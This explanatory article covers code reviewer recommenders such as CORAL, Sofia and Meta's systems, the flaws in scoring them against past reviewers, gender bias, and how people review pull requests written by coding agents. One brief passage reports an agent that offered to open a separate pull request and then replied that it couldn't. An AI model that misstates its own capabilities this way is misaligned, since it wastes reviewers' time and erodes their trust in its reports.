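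The measure is cosine similarity. If each item counts once, this is the number of items two lists share, divided by the square root of the product of their lengths. Suppose Ruth's pull request uses four libraries. An earlier pull request also used four, including three of the same ones, so its score is 3/√(4 × 4), or 0.75. Another used four but shared only one with Ruth's, so its score is 0.25. If Leo reviewed both earlier pull requests, his score is the sum of their scores, 1.0.

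Rahman and colleagues call this cross-project experience, but CORRECT infers it from recent reviews in the current project. If Priya spent years using the PDF library elsewhere in the company but hasn't reviewed any of the last 30 pull requests here, CORRECT won't suggest her. It is also uncertain how much this experience helps, since Rahman, Roy and Kula compared useful comments with others and found no significant difference in library experience.

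Microsoft's CORAL uses a much wider range of records. Zhang, Bird and colleagues wanted to find qualified people who had never touched the changed files (*Using Large-scale Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Code Review Recommendations at Microsoft*, 2022). They built a graph, a network of points and connections, from the records of 332 code repositories. Its roughly 5.9 million points represent people, pull requests, files, repositories, work items (such as bug reports) and words. A connection might show that someone reviewed a pull request, that a pull request changed a file, or that a word appeared in a pull request's title.

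CORAL represents each point by a list of numbers, called an embedding. A neural network calculates the embedding by combining the point's own numbers with those of its neighbours, using different weights for different kinds of connection. It reduces the influence of points with many connections, so a file that hundreds of people change counts for less. The network does this calculation twice, so information can travel two steps, for example from a word to a pull request and then to the person who reviewed it.

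To estimate how likely it is that two points are connected, CORAL multiplies their embeddings number by number and adds up the results. It then converts the total, *s*, into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose the embedding of Ruth's pull request is (1, 2) and Daniel's is (2, 1). The total is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, which gives a probability of 98%. If Leo's is (−1, 0), the total is −1 and the probability is 27%, so Daniel ranks higher. Real embeddings are much longer. Training adjusts the network's weights so that pairs connected in the records get high probabilities and randomly chosen unconnected pairs get low ones.

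CORAL learns which people tended to review which changes, not whose reviews were best. Zhang and colleagues found that it did better than Microsoft's existing recommender on projects with many developers, but worse on small ones. In a small project, most of the suitable people have probably worked on the files already, so a simple search of the file history may be enough.

The recommenders differ most when someone adds a new file:

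| Recommender | What counts as evidence of expertise | What it can do for a new file |
|---|---|---|
| ReviewBot | Work on the same lines | Nothing, because the lines have no history |
| cHRev | Comments on the same file | Nothing by this formula, because nobody has commented |
| RevFinder | Reviews of files with similar paths | Suggest people who reviewed files with a similar location or name |
| TIE | Similar paths and similar wording | Also use the description of the change |
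| CORRECT | Reviews of changes with similar libraries and technologies | Suggest people who recently reviewed code that uses the same ones |
| CORAL | Connections through people, files, words and other records | Use the author's past work, the description and any older files in the change |

A tool based on cHRev could handle new files by counting comments across the whole directory. All six recommenders work poorly for a new project with no files or reviews, although CORAL can use the author's work in other repositories.

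### Spreading work and knowledge

If a recommender always chooses the person with the most experience, that person does the next review too, gains still more experience and becomes even more likely to be chosen again. RevFinder's scores can only grow. Mirsaeedi and Rigby (2020), in *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation*, studied what happens to a project's knowledge when its reviewers leave. They used three measures:

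- Expertise is the share of the files in a change that its reviewers have changed or reviewed before.
- Core workload is the number of reviews done by the ten busiest reviewers in a three-month period.
- Files at risk are files that at most one active developer knows, where knowing a file means having changed or reviewed it.

These aims can conflict. Suppose Ruth changes `labels.py`, which only Agnes knows. If Agnes reviews the change, expertise is 100%, and both women now know the file. But if Agnes then leaves, only Ruth knows it, so the file is at risk. If Leo reviews the change instead, expertise is zero, but Ruth and Leo both know the file after Agnes leaves.

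Mirsaeedi and Rigby compared recommenders by replaying the history of real projects. For each past change, the simulation replaced one of the actual reviewers with the recommender's choice and updated the record of who knew which files. They compared the three measures in the simulation with their values in the actual history.

Choosing reviewers by file ownership increased the number of files at risk by up to 65%, because knowledge stayed with a small core group. Favouring people who would learn most from a review and were likely to stay with the project reduced the files at risk by 29%, but it also cut expertise by 26%, which the researchers considered unacceptable.

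A recommender called Sofia switches between the two approaches. It recommends an expert if each file in the change has several people who know it. If too few people know one of the files, it recommends someone who would learn from the review and is likely to stay on the project. A later version, SofiaWL, also prefers experts who have few reviews in progress. The table shows simulated results as percentage differences from what actually happened.

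| Recommender | Expertise | Reviewing load | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia | +6% | +0.09% (core workload) | −28% |
| SofiaWL | +3% | −12% (concentration of work) | −28% |

The two load figures aren't comparable. Core workload is a total, whereas SofiaWL's developers measured how unevenly the reviews were distributed. A total can hide an uneven split. If Agnes does 500 reviews and nine colleagues do 10 each, the total is 590, the same as if all ten did 59 each.

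Sofia can raise average expertise while sending some changes to people who don't know the files, because it still chooses experts for changes to well-known files and the original reviewers weren't always experts. Expertise may still fall on changes to files that few people know. For `labels.py`, Sofia would favour someone like Leo over the only colleague who might remember an unwritten rule about address labels.

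The simulations also assume that one review is enough for a person to know a file. If Leo approves the change to `labels.py` after a quick look, the file counts as safer, although he may be unable to maintain it. The 28% reduction is therefore in files that few people have seen, and the reduction in files that few people understand is probably smaller. A simulation also can't show whether Leo would have accepted the request, or whether he would have missed a fault that Agnes would have caught.

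Code authors may not follow a recommender's suggestions. Rigby, Rogers and Suskin report that authors at Meta often passed over the top suggestion from a workload-balancing recommender, though they did choose less busy reviewers who had reasonable expertise.

Adding a reviewer avoids having to choose between Agnes and Leo. *The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer*, a 2026 paper, proposes this for changes to files that at most one active developer knows. Agnes could check the change to `labels.py` while Leo learned from it. The extra review takes a second person's time, so it makes sense to limit it to these at-risk files.

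### Recommenders from 2025 and 2026

Some recent recommenders use language models to compare changes. *Code context-based reviewer recommendation* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combines file paths with titles and commit messages, and uses a language model to pick out keywords and compare their meanings. TIE could learn only from the words in past requests, whereas a language model can match "voucher" with "gift card" even if no earlier change used both. The basic assumption is still that people who reviewed similar changes are good candidates.

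Meta uses a language model to select which changes need an additional reviewer, and a separate program to choose that reviewer. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Meta trained a version of its Llama model on past changes, labelled 1 if they had caused a serious incident and 0 if they hadn't. The probability the model gives to "1" for a new change is used as its risk score. The 5% of changes with the highest scores get an additional reviewer.

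Meta's older recommender learned to predict who would take any action on a change, because the company wanted faster reviews. A one-word approval counted as much as a careful discussion, and engineers complained that the suggested people often lacked the relevant knowledge. For the new recommender, Paraspatki and colleagues scored past reviewers on a continuous scale. They scored higher if they had changed or reviewed the files, worked with the author, or commented or acted on changes to the same files, with more weight on recent activity. They lost points if they often withdrew from reviews.

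The program learns to reproduce these scores with LambdaMART, a method that compares pairs of candidates for the same change and builds many small decision trees to rank them. The program can use information that public projects don't have, such as how long a candidate has spent looking at the author's changes in the past 90 days. Authors and reviewers can replace the suggested person and give a reason, such as "does not have context". Meta can use these reasons to improve the recommender.

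Giving reviewers credit for having worked with the author is questionable. In Nova, reviewers who had often reviewed the same author's changes wrote slightly less useful comments. Familiar colleagues may respond faster or take more interest in the change, so Meta could have good reasons to prefer them. But the recommender might keep sending an author's riskiest changes to the people most used to trusting that author.

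*MORCoRA* (Chen and Hayashi, 2024) reverses the usual task by choosing code changes to suit the available reviewers. Chen and Hayashi noticed that programs that search for ways to restructure code can propose good improvements that nobody has the time or knowledge to check. In one open-source project, a reviewer handling seven other pull requests put off a restructuring for lack of time.

MORCoRA therefore looks for sets of edits that improve the code, keep related code together and have a suitable reviewer who isn't too busy. It produces several near-optimal compromises between these three aims, and a manager picks one. Its measure of expertise also discounts old edits less than cHRev's does. The credit for an edit rises steadily from 0 for the project's first edit to 1 for its latest. In a four-year-old project, an edit from two years ago still gets half credit, while cHRev's recency term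 would be close to zero.

Coding agents create a problem similar to the one MORCoRA was designed for, since an agent can produce changes faster than people can review them. Recommenders for agent-authored pull requests still seem to be at the proposal stage. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) outlines one that would consider expertise, familiarity with the code, workload and the need to share knowledge. These are much the same aims as SofiaWL's.

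Agent-authored changes could also distort the records that recommenders use. If an agent writes `labels.py` and Ruth submits it from her own account, a program that counts authorship will treat her as an expert on the file, even if she has barely read it. The shop would also count her as someone who knows the file when it calculates which files are at risk. RevFinder and cHRev avoid this error because they count only reviews, but RevFinder would still give full credit to a colleague who approved the agent's code without reading it.

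## Does a recommender's accuracy show that it picks good reviewers?

Researchers usually measure a recommender's accuracy by how often it names the people who reviewed past changes. Those people weren't necessarily the best choice, so a high score doesn't show that the recommender picks good reviewers. In one open-source community, most of the suggestions that counted as wrong by this measure were suitable. At Meta, a more accurate recommender had no detectable effect on how long reviews took, and the trials didn't measure whether comments became more useful or fewer defects got through.

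### Top-k accuracy and mean reciprocal rank

Researchers test a recommender on a project's old changes. They hide the names of the people who reviewed each change, have the recommender suggest reviewers, and score its suggestions against the hidden names, which are called the ground truth.

Top-*k* accuracy is the share of changes for which at least one of the first *k* people on the list actually reviewed the change. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also takes account of how high that person ranked. Each change scores 1 divided by the rank of the highest-placed person who reviewed it, or 0 if nobody on the list did. MRR is the average of these scores.

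Suppose a recommender lists five people for each of four changes at the bookshop:

| Change | Rank of the actual reviewer | In the top 1? | In the top 3? | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift vouchers | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Address labels | 2 | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| Search page | 4 | No | No | 0.25 |
| Postage refunds | Not listed | No | No | 0 |
| Overall | | 25% | 50% | 0.44 |

The reciprocal of MRR equals the average rank only if the rank is always the same. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* nevertheless equates an MRR of 0.37 at Ericsson with an average rank of 2.7, which is 1/0.37. Ranks of 1 and 10, for example, average 5.5, but their MRR is 0.55, whose reciprocal is 1.8.

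Zhang and colleagues report that Microsoft's CORAL has a top-1 accuracy of 50%, a top-3 accuracy of 73% and a top-7 accuracy of 80%. They also report a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.72 for lists of seven, but by their own formula, the MRR can't be higher than about 0.63 with these accuracies. Half of the changes score 1, another 23% score at most 1/2, and another 7% score at most 1/4.

### Losing points for naming a better reviewer

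In the bookshop example, the recommender scored zero on the postage refund change. Suppose it put Agnes first, because she knows the refund code, and left Daniel off the list. Ruth had asked Daniel to review the change because he sits at the next desk. He noticed the zero total but not the discount, and customers received the wrong refunds until May. Agnes would probably have caught the mistake, but researchers would still count the recommendation as wrong because Daniel was the actual reviewer.

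A second recommender that made the same recommendations for the other three changes but ranked Daniel first for this one would have a top-1 accuracy of 50% and an MRR of 0.69. Both scores would be higher than the first recommender's because the second one repeated Ruth's mistake.

Testing a recommender against recorded reviewers is circular, because it uses past choices to judge a program that is supposed to improve on them. Zhang and colleagues point out that if code authors had always chosen the right reviewers, "there would be no need for a recommender in the first place". They used the method anyway, because most earlier researchers had. Rahman and colleagues called it one of the most effective ways to evaluate a recommender, and used it to test CORRECT on 13,081 pull requests at Vendasta. Davila and Nunes found 29 evaluations of code review tools that involved no human subjects, and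 more than half were of reviewer recommenders.

The records also include people who contributed very little. *Modeling Review History for Reviewer Recommendation* (2022) acknowledges that its data contained superficial comments such as "OK" and "fine", and that the recorded reviewers may not have been suitable. A recommender that predicts these reviewers is still scored as correct.

A recommender can also predict reviewers well with little information about who understands the code. In the model that Meta introduced in 2022, the time a candidate had spent looking at the author's earlier changes accounted for about 41% of the predictive power. The number of reviews assigned to the candidate accounted for another 31%, and past changes to the files under review accounted for only 5%. These shares are approximate because the measures overlap, but they suggest that the model's predictions were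 based mostly on who usually reviews whose work.

### How unreliable are past choices?

*Investigating the validity of ground truth in code reviewer recommendation studies* (Doğan, Tüzün and colleagues, 2019) used an informal literature review and data from earlier studies to compare how people choose reviewers in practice with how recommenders do. It concluded that the ground truth in such studies is potentially problematic. Attribute substitution, the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one, is relevant to this argument. Ruth needed to know who was best qualified to check her change, but she may have asked herself who was nearby instead.

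This argument shows that past choices can be wrong, but not how often. *Is Historical Data an Appropriate Benchmark for Reviewer Recommendation Systems?* (Gauthier, Lamothe and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two errors in scoring. A score is too high if the recommender gets credit for naming someone who was a poor choice at the time, and too low if it loses credit for naming someone suitable who didn't review the change.

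The researchers surveyed and interviewed people who work on Gerrit. In a talk about the work, Gauthier reported that the second error was far more common. The suggestion was appropriate in 74% of the cases that counted as incorrect by the historical record.

If that rate applied to a recommender that matched the record for 60 changes out of 100, about 30 of its 40 supposed errors would be good suggestions. Its true success rate would be about 90% if all 60 matches were also good choices. But "apt" is a low standard, and in a community where many people could review a given change, members might also approve of a colleague picked at random. The 74% is therefore better evidence that the usual scores are too low than that the recommender chose well.

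If the usual test underestimates two recommenders by about the same amount, the comparison between them is still mostly sound. But it will underestimate a recommender designed to find people whom authors overlook, such as CORAL, more than one that repeats the authors' habits, so it can rank the two in the wrong order.

Other researchers have tried to remove the bad choices from the record. *Detection and elimination of systematic labeling bias in code reviewer recommendation systems* (Tecimer, Tüzün and colleagues, 2021) treated reviewers as bad choices if they had approved a bug fix that didn't permanently fix the bug. It tested five recommendation methods on two open-source projects, Hive and Qt Creator. Removing the suspect cases raised MRR by up to 26%. A follow-up, *Cleaning ground truth data in software task assignment*, reports an average gain of 18% for three methods that learn from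 data.

These gains don't necessarily mean better recommendations, since MRR still measures agreement with past choices. If researchers remove cases from the test as well as from the training data, the score can rise even if the recommender stays the same. In the bookshop example, dropping the postage refund change would raise MRR from 0.44 to 0.58, a gain of 33%, with the same lists. A failed fix can also be the author's fault, or the result of a bug too difficult for any reviewer to catch.

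Some recommendations are wrong regardless of who actually reviewed the change. *Characterizing the Prevalence Distribution and Duration of Stale Reviewer Recommendations* (2025) is about one such error, in which the recommender suggests people who no longer contribute to the project. Researchers can detect this error from activity records without deciding who the best reviewer would have been.

### Learning from the future, and from another recommender

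Accuracy can also look too high if a recommender is trained on changes made after the ones used to test it. Suppose Priya reviews `vouchers.py` for the first time in March and again in April and May. If researchers test the recommender on the March review and train it on the later ones, it can "predict" that Priya will review the file in March. In real use, it would not have had the later reviews to learn from.

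Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they split CORAL's data at random, not by date. They had wanted to test the pull requests in order, retraining the model after each one, but this was too slow and expensive. CORAL also used the final description and list of files for each pull request, which the author may have revised during the review. Both problems could have raised its top-3 accuracy of 73%, but the researchers didn't measure the effect.

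A recommender may also have influenced the choices in the record. Suppose authors would choose the first person on an old recommender's list for 40% of changes without seeing the list, but for 60% after seeing it. A new program that copies the old one will then have a top-1 accuracy of 60%, but a third of its apparent successes will exist only because the old program was in use.

While Microsoft was collecting the data for CORAL, it was already using a recommender based on file history that automatically added reviewers to pull requests. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the recorded reviewers were added by that recommender and how many were chosen by the pull request authors.

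### What happens when developers use a recommender?

Kovalenko, Tintarev and colleagues compared the recommended reviewers with the actual ones in more than 21,000 reviews at a company that already used a recommender (*Does reviewer recommendation help developers?*, 2019). They found no evidence that the recommendations influenced which reviewers developers chose. In interviews and a survey, developers said the suggestions were relevant but rarely gave them useful information. A larger study at a second company had the same result.

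The two companies were Microsoft and JetBrains, which makes programming tools. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, the suggested reviewers were obvious to code authors 52% of the time at Microsoft and 63% at JetBrains. Code authors sometimes clicked on a suggestion only because clicking was quicker than typing the name. Developers also wanted to know how busy the candidates were and how well they still knew the code.

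An obvious suggestion can be accurate but have little value. If Ruth always asks Agnes to review refund code, a program that suggests Agnes every time will be 100% accurate, but it will save Ruth only a few keystrokes.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether CORAL could find reviewers whom Microsoft's existing recommender had missed. They chose 500 recent pull requests, picked one of CORAL's top two suggestions for each, and asked that person whether the pull request was relevant to them. Of the 287 who replied, 170 (59%) said they would comment or take some other action, 24 (8%) wanted only to be informed, and 93 (32%) said it wasn't relevant. The usual test would not count CORAL's suggestions of those 170 people as correct, because they hadn't been invited to review.

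Saying yes to a researcher is easier than doing a review, and willingness doesn't show that someone would review well. The researchers also note that people may have said yes to please the interviewer. If none of the 213 people who didn't reply would have taken part, the share who were willing falls to 34%.

The researchers seem to have used that lower figure to compare CORAL with the existing recommender. In projects with more than 100 developers, 37% of the people CORAL suggested were willing to take part, compared with 19% who actually did so after the existing recommender added them. CORAL's disadvantage in small projects (23% compared with 35%) was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think the comparison was slightly unfair to CORAL, because people whose names appear publicly on a pull request feel pressure to respond. But the comparison also favours CORAL in one way,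 because the people added by the existing recommender had to do real work to count as taking part.

Most refusals were due to outdated information. Of 78 people who gave a reason, 71 said the pull request was no longer relevant to them, usually because they had moved to another area or team.

In 2020, Strand and colleagues tested a recommender at Ericsson that used file history and recent workload. It had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.37 on past changes, but when they examined 47 changes, they found no reduction in review time or reviewers' workload. Ericsson decided not to introduce it. With so few changes, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit.

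Microsoft had better results with a recommender called WhoDo, which lowers a candidate's score if they have many open reviews. Reviews took 14% to 21% less time, depending on the project. Meta tried a similar approach in a randomised trial and found no significant change in review time.

### Three randomised trials at Meta

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* reports three trials. Authors couldn't tell which recommender they had, because the review page looked the same either way.

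| Trial | What Meta compared | Size | Significant changes | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | A new recommender with the old one | 82,000 changes | Top-1 accuracy rose from 43% to 53% and top-3 accuracy from 59% to 73%; authors clicked on a suggestion for 27% more changes | Review time; time reviewers spent looking at each change |
| Winter 2023 | Ranking less busy people higher, with the 2022 ranking | 28,000 authors | Workload of the top suggestion fell by 18%; top-1 accuracy fell by 5 points | Review time; time spent looking; total clicks |
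| Spring 2023 | Assigning one recommended person as well as a team, with assigning only the team | 12,500 authors | Review time fell by 11.6% | Time spent looking |

In these trials, a suggestion counted as accurate if the suggested person commented or took some other action on the change. Some of the increase in clicks in the first trial came from the new program's speed. For the slowest tenth of changes, the old program took more than four seconds to display suggestions, and the new one took 0.3 seconds or more. The new program also produced suggestions for 9% more changes. Among changes with suggestions, the share where authors clicked on one rose from 16.8% to 19.6%, an increase of about 17%.

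These numbers also support Kovalenko and colleagues' conclusion that many suggestions are obvious. With the new recommender, at least one of the top three people it suggested took part in 73% of reviews, but authors clicked on a suggestion for only about 20% of changes. So in roughly half of all changes, a recommended person took part although the author hadn't clicked on a suggestion. Some authors may have read a name on the list and typed it, but many probably knew whom to ask.

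The second trial shows that a test on past data can greatly overestimate the effects of a new ranking. Before the trial, Meta's researchers replayed 1.2 million past reviews and predicted that the new ranking would cut the top-suggested reviewer's workload by 73% and top-1 accuracy by 21 points. In the trial, they fell by 18% and 5 points. The replay assumed that authors would take the top suggestion, but the share of changes on which they clicked the top name fell from 30% to 20%. Simulations such as Sofia's rely on a similar assumption, so their predicted benefits may also be too large.

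Only the third trial made reviews faster, but it doesn't show that the recommender chose the right people. In the comparison group, authors had asked a whole team for a review, and each member could assume that someone else would do it. Naming any one member of the team might have sped up reviews just as much. To find out, Meta would have to compare recommended reviewers with team members chosen at random.

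### Do recommenders favour men?

Past choices of reviewer may reflect prejudice as well as convenience. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* cites a study at Google by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, which found that code authors chose men as reviewers more often than women. A program trained on such choices can learn the same preference, and it will score higher on the usual accuracy test if it does.

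Mohajer, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Fairness of Machine Learning Based Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested this with RevFinder and CORMS, a recommender that adds a machine-learning method to RevFinder's comparison of file paths. They started with 34 open-source projects and kept the four in which they could identify the gender of at least 90% of reviewers and found more than one woman. Those four had 5 to 17 women each. They concluded that men received on average 7.25% more recommendations than their share of reviewers would justify.

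The researchers subtracted women's share of the recommendations from men's, then did the same with their shares of the reviewers. The gap in recommendations was larger than the gap in reviewers by 15 percentage points in a project called BSSW, 8 in Shopify, and 3 each in Node.js and GetSentry, an average of 7.25. Each point that men gain is also a point that women lose, so it widens the gap by two points. The average of 7.25 therefore means that men's share of the recommendations was only about 3.6 points higher than their share of the reviewers.

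BSSW accounts for about half of the total. It had nine men and nine women, and the measure counts a skew towards either group, so lists with more women than men also contributed to its 15 points. The results are clearer for Shopify, where women made up 10% of reviewers but received only about 1.5% of RevFinder's recommendations when it listed six people. But in Node.js, RevFinder slightly favoured women in lists of four or six.

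Mohajer and colleagues attribute the bias to the small number of women and to the recommenders' preference for people who already do many reviews. In Shopify, the busiest 14% of reviewers were all men. The researchers tried two existing methods for reordering the lists. Both gave men and women equal shares in BSSW, but in Shopify and GetSentry one of them removed women from the recommendations altogether. They then proposed their own method, which they say does much better.

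Correcting the bias can also lower accuracy even if the reviewers are just as good. With lists of six, reordering the recommendations reduced RevFinder's accuracy in BSSW from 88% to 83%, although CORMS's accuracy rose from 84% to 87%. If authors had passed over qualified women, suggesting those women would lower a recommender's accuracy.

### A test that doesn't depend on past choices

A company could test whether a recommender picks good reviewers by randomly assigning each change to the recommender's first suggestion, the person the author wanted, or a randomly chosen colleague who works on the same system. The third group would show whether choosing carefully matters at all. The company would then compare the groups on two outcomes.

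The first is the usefulness of the comments. Code authors could rate them, but they might be kinder to reviewers they had chosen, so other developers should also judge the comments without seeing who wrote them. The second is missed defects, which researchers could trace from later bug fixes with SZZ. SZZ makes mistakes, but random assignment should spread them about equally across the groups. Researchers would also need to keep each change in its original group even if the assigned reviewer declined. Otherwise, a recommender could look good because busy reviewers refused the difficult changes.

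Nobody appears to have run this test with either outcome. Rigby and colleagues came closer in a later trial on more than 15,000 changes at Meta. The review tool suggested an additional reviewer for risky changes, and the researchers asked whether this led to more thorough reviews by better-qualified people. But, as with super review at Mozilla, any benefit could come just from having another reviewer.

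The test wouldn't need to be very large if the company assigned reviewers directly. Suppose 20% of changes have a defect that the reviewer misses, and better reviewers would reduce this to 17%. Comparing two groups of about 2,600 changes each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the company only suggested reviewers, and authors followed the suggestion for one change in five, the overall difference would shrink to 0.6 percentage points. The trial would then need more than 25 times as many changes, well over the 82,000 in Meta's first trial.

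## Who reviews agent-written pull requests, and what do they comment on?

In one group of open-source projects, people left comments on about 30% of agent-authored pull requests, almost exactly the same share as for human-authored ones. But people rarely reviewed an agent's change without an AI reviewer also taking part, and about a quarter of their comments were instructions to an agent. No study appears to have measured how well these people knew the files.

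### The person behind an agent's change

Suppose the bookshop wants a new format for its address labels. Agnes could ask Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to write the code, and Copilot would open the pull request from its own account. Or she could use Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, and open the pull request from her account. Either way, Agnes knows the bookshop's software, chose the task, and may have read the code before anyone else.

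Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, collected pull requests opened from December 2024 to September 2026 in about 4,000 GitHub projects. Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules opened pull requests from their own accounts, while Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and usually Cursor used a developer's account. Changes by the latter three agents received 53% of the 92,042 human comments on agent code that Farrag analysed. The account that opened the pull request belonged to an owner, member or collaborator of the project for 43% of the comments on Claude Code's changes, 38% for Codex and 51% for Cursor. The figure for Copilot was only 1%, but a project insider may have requested many of its changes too.

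An agent-written pull request can therefore have an informed person behind it, though coming from an insider's account doesn't prove that the insider read the code. Reviewers seem to care who prompted the agent, since respondents to the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) put more weight on the prompter's expertise than on the usual facts about an author.

The choice of account also affects research, because researchers who identify agents only by account name will count Agnes's Claude Code change as human work.

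### People, AI reviewers, or both

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared agent-authored and human-authored pull requests in the same projects. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents. They don't state the period, but most of the data is probably from 2025. Before comparing the groups, they removed from the human group 1,044 pull requests that agents or other bots had created.

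| | Agent-authored | Human-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Reviewed by people only (share of those reviewed) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Reviewed by AI only (share of those reviewed) | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Reviewed by both (share of those reviewed) | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Any human reviewer (share of all pull requests) | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments that steered an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

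People took part in reviews about equally often in both groups. The gap between 8.1% and 25.2% comes from how often an AI reviewer took part alongside them.

People wrote less about the agents' code, with 1.4 comments per agent-authored pull request they reviewed, compared with 2.4 per human-authored one. These counts leave out comments that steered an agent or triggered other automatic tools, but they include remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM", so even 1.4 overstates the amount of criticism. Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size of the change, so the agents' changes may have contained less to discuss.

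But some steering comments may be real reviews. The researchers' program looked for an agent's name together with a command such as "fix" or "update". If Daniel wrote "@copilot fix the crash when the order total is zero", the program would count his comment as steering, even though he had found a fault. He would have phrased it as an order only because the author was an agent that could carry it out.

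Many agent-authored pull requests have no recorded review. Duma and colleagues found none for 61% of the 33,596 they examined. The share was 74% in projects outside the comparison and 29% in those within it, so the result depends heavily on the choice of projects. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports no review comments on 90.6% of pull requests and 98.2% of those by Codex. It probably counts only comments attached to lines of code, while Duma and colleagues also collected general discussion. Neither method can detect a review in which a maintainer reads a change carefully and merges it without commenting.

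This light reviewing doesn't seem to have let in more bugs from agents than from people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, from popular Python projects and submitted by November 2025. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. However, developers mostly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, which may carry less risk.

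### Core and peripheral developers

Developers with more experience of a project commented more on agents' changes and were less likely to merge them without running automatic checks. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied 9,427 closed agent-authored pull requests from 1,391 GitHub projects, with data up to 1 August 2025. They compared two groups of developers but did not include human-authored pull requests.

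The researchers measured experience roughly as the number of pull requests a developer had written or reviewed, divided by all closed pull requests in the project. If the forty changes to the refund module were the bookshop's only closed pull requests, Agnes would score 10/40, or 25%, for the ten she wrote. Daniel would score 17/40, or 42.5%, for one written and sixteen reviewed. The researchers called roughly the top fifth of developers core and the rest peripheral. Because the score is a share of the project's work, a developer needs fewer pull requests to get a high score in a small project. Peripheral developers weren't necessarily newcomers, since everyone in the study had written a pull request before 2025.

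| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 390 | 1,311 |
| Average number of agent-authored pull requests per developer | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Median review comments per pull request | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Comments about functional faults | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| Accepted changes that a developer edited first | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged without running any automatic checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |

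The difference in functional faults could be due to chance, because the researchers classified only about 170 comments from each group. Core developers more often suggested another solution, while peripheral developers more often suggested reorganising the code. The figures for edited changes are doubtful, since the paper elsewhere gives 4,339 edited pull requests, which would be 64% of those accepted. The gap in automatic checks is harder to dismiss, though a few peripheral developers who used agents heavily may explain part of it.

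Only 22% of the accepted pull requests had any review comments. In 93% of them, the developer who gave the agent its task also merged the result. Cynthia and colleagues used that group to analyze automatic checks and didn't present the 93% as a finding, but it may be the most important number in the study because it suggests that the main human check on an agent's code usually came from the person who had asked for it. That person knows what the change is for, which reviewers often don't. But if Agnes forgets that schools have sixty days to pay when she writes the instructions, she may well forget it again when she reads the result.

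### What the comments are about

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, sorted comments on 3,177 agent-authored pull requests from AIDev into twelve themes. They give no period and have no human-authored pull requests for comparison. A language model did the sorting, and it agreed with a human annotator on 79% of a test sample. These were the most common themes among the 19,007 comments it could classify:

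| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Functionality, logic and new features | 38.5% |
| Simplifying or restructuring code | 14.0% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing or restoring something | 10.0% |

Testing accounted for just over 5% and security for 2.9%. The largest theme, at 38.5%, is very broad and includes suggestions about how to build a feature, which Turzo and Bosu would have put in a different category. The figure therefore doesn't mean that agents' code gets four times as many comments about functional faults as Nova's code did.

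Haider and Zimmermann added the "undo" theme because so many comments asked to restore deleted files or revert unnecessary edits. Reviewers can often spot an unrelated deletion without knowing the project well, but they need more knowledge to judge whether the deleted code mattered.

These themes may not show what human reviewers care about. Haider and Zimmermann don't describe removing comments by AI reviewers, and Duma and colleagues found that AI wrote 72% of review comments on agent-written pull requests in the same part of AIDev.

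Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) separated human reviewers from AI ones in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. They collected conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 GitHub projects from 2022 to November 2025. People started 6,519 conversations about agents' code and 116,874 about human code. They asked questions to understand the code in 17% of their first comments on agents' code, compared with 31% on human code. They made a suggestion without asking a question or pointing out a weakness in 33% of first comments on agents' code, compared with 12% on human code.

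Reviewers may ask an agent fewer questions because they set the task and already know its purpose. They may also think an agent's explanation isn't worth having, or find it quicker to tell the agent what to change. If so, the project could lose some of the explanations that authors used to write for their colleagues.

Conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer than those about human code, which averaged 1.76 comments. That is about one extra comment in every five conversations. The count includes the agent's replies, and the Microsoft study found that human authors often fix a problem without answering. Some of the extra length may therefore come from agents answering more often rather than from extra work by reviewers.

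Some agents waste reviewers' time, however. In one sixteen-turn conversation, an agent offered to move part of its change to a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

Zhong and colleagues identified an agent's code by the account that opened the pull request, so their human group includes code that developers wrote with an agent and submitted themselves. This could hide part of any difference between the two groups. The human group also goes back to 2022, before most of these agents existed, so changes in how people review could have created a difference.

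### Pointing to code outside the change

A reviewer who knows the project can tell an agent about code it missed. When an agent changed documentation in the Phoenix project, a reviewer suggested giving more prominence to `async_evaluate_dataframe`, a function in a file the agent hadn't touched. Farrag wrote a program to count comments like this.

Suppose an agent edits `labels.py` and Agnes comments, "Use `format_postcode()` here." The program handles her comment in four steps:

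1. It picks out file paths, links and names written as code, in this case `format_postcode()`.
2. It skips names that already appear in the lines she is commenting on.
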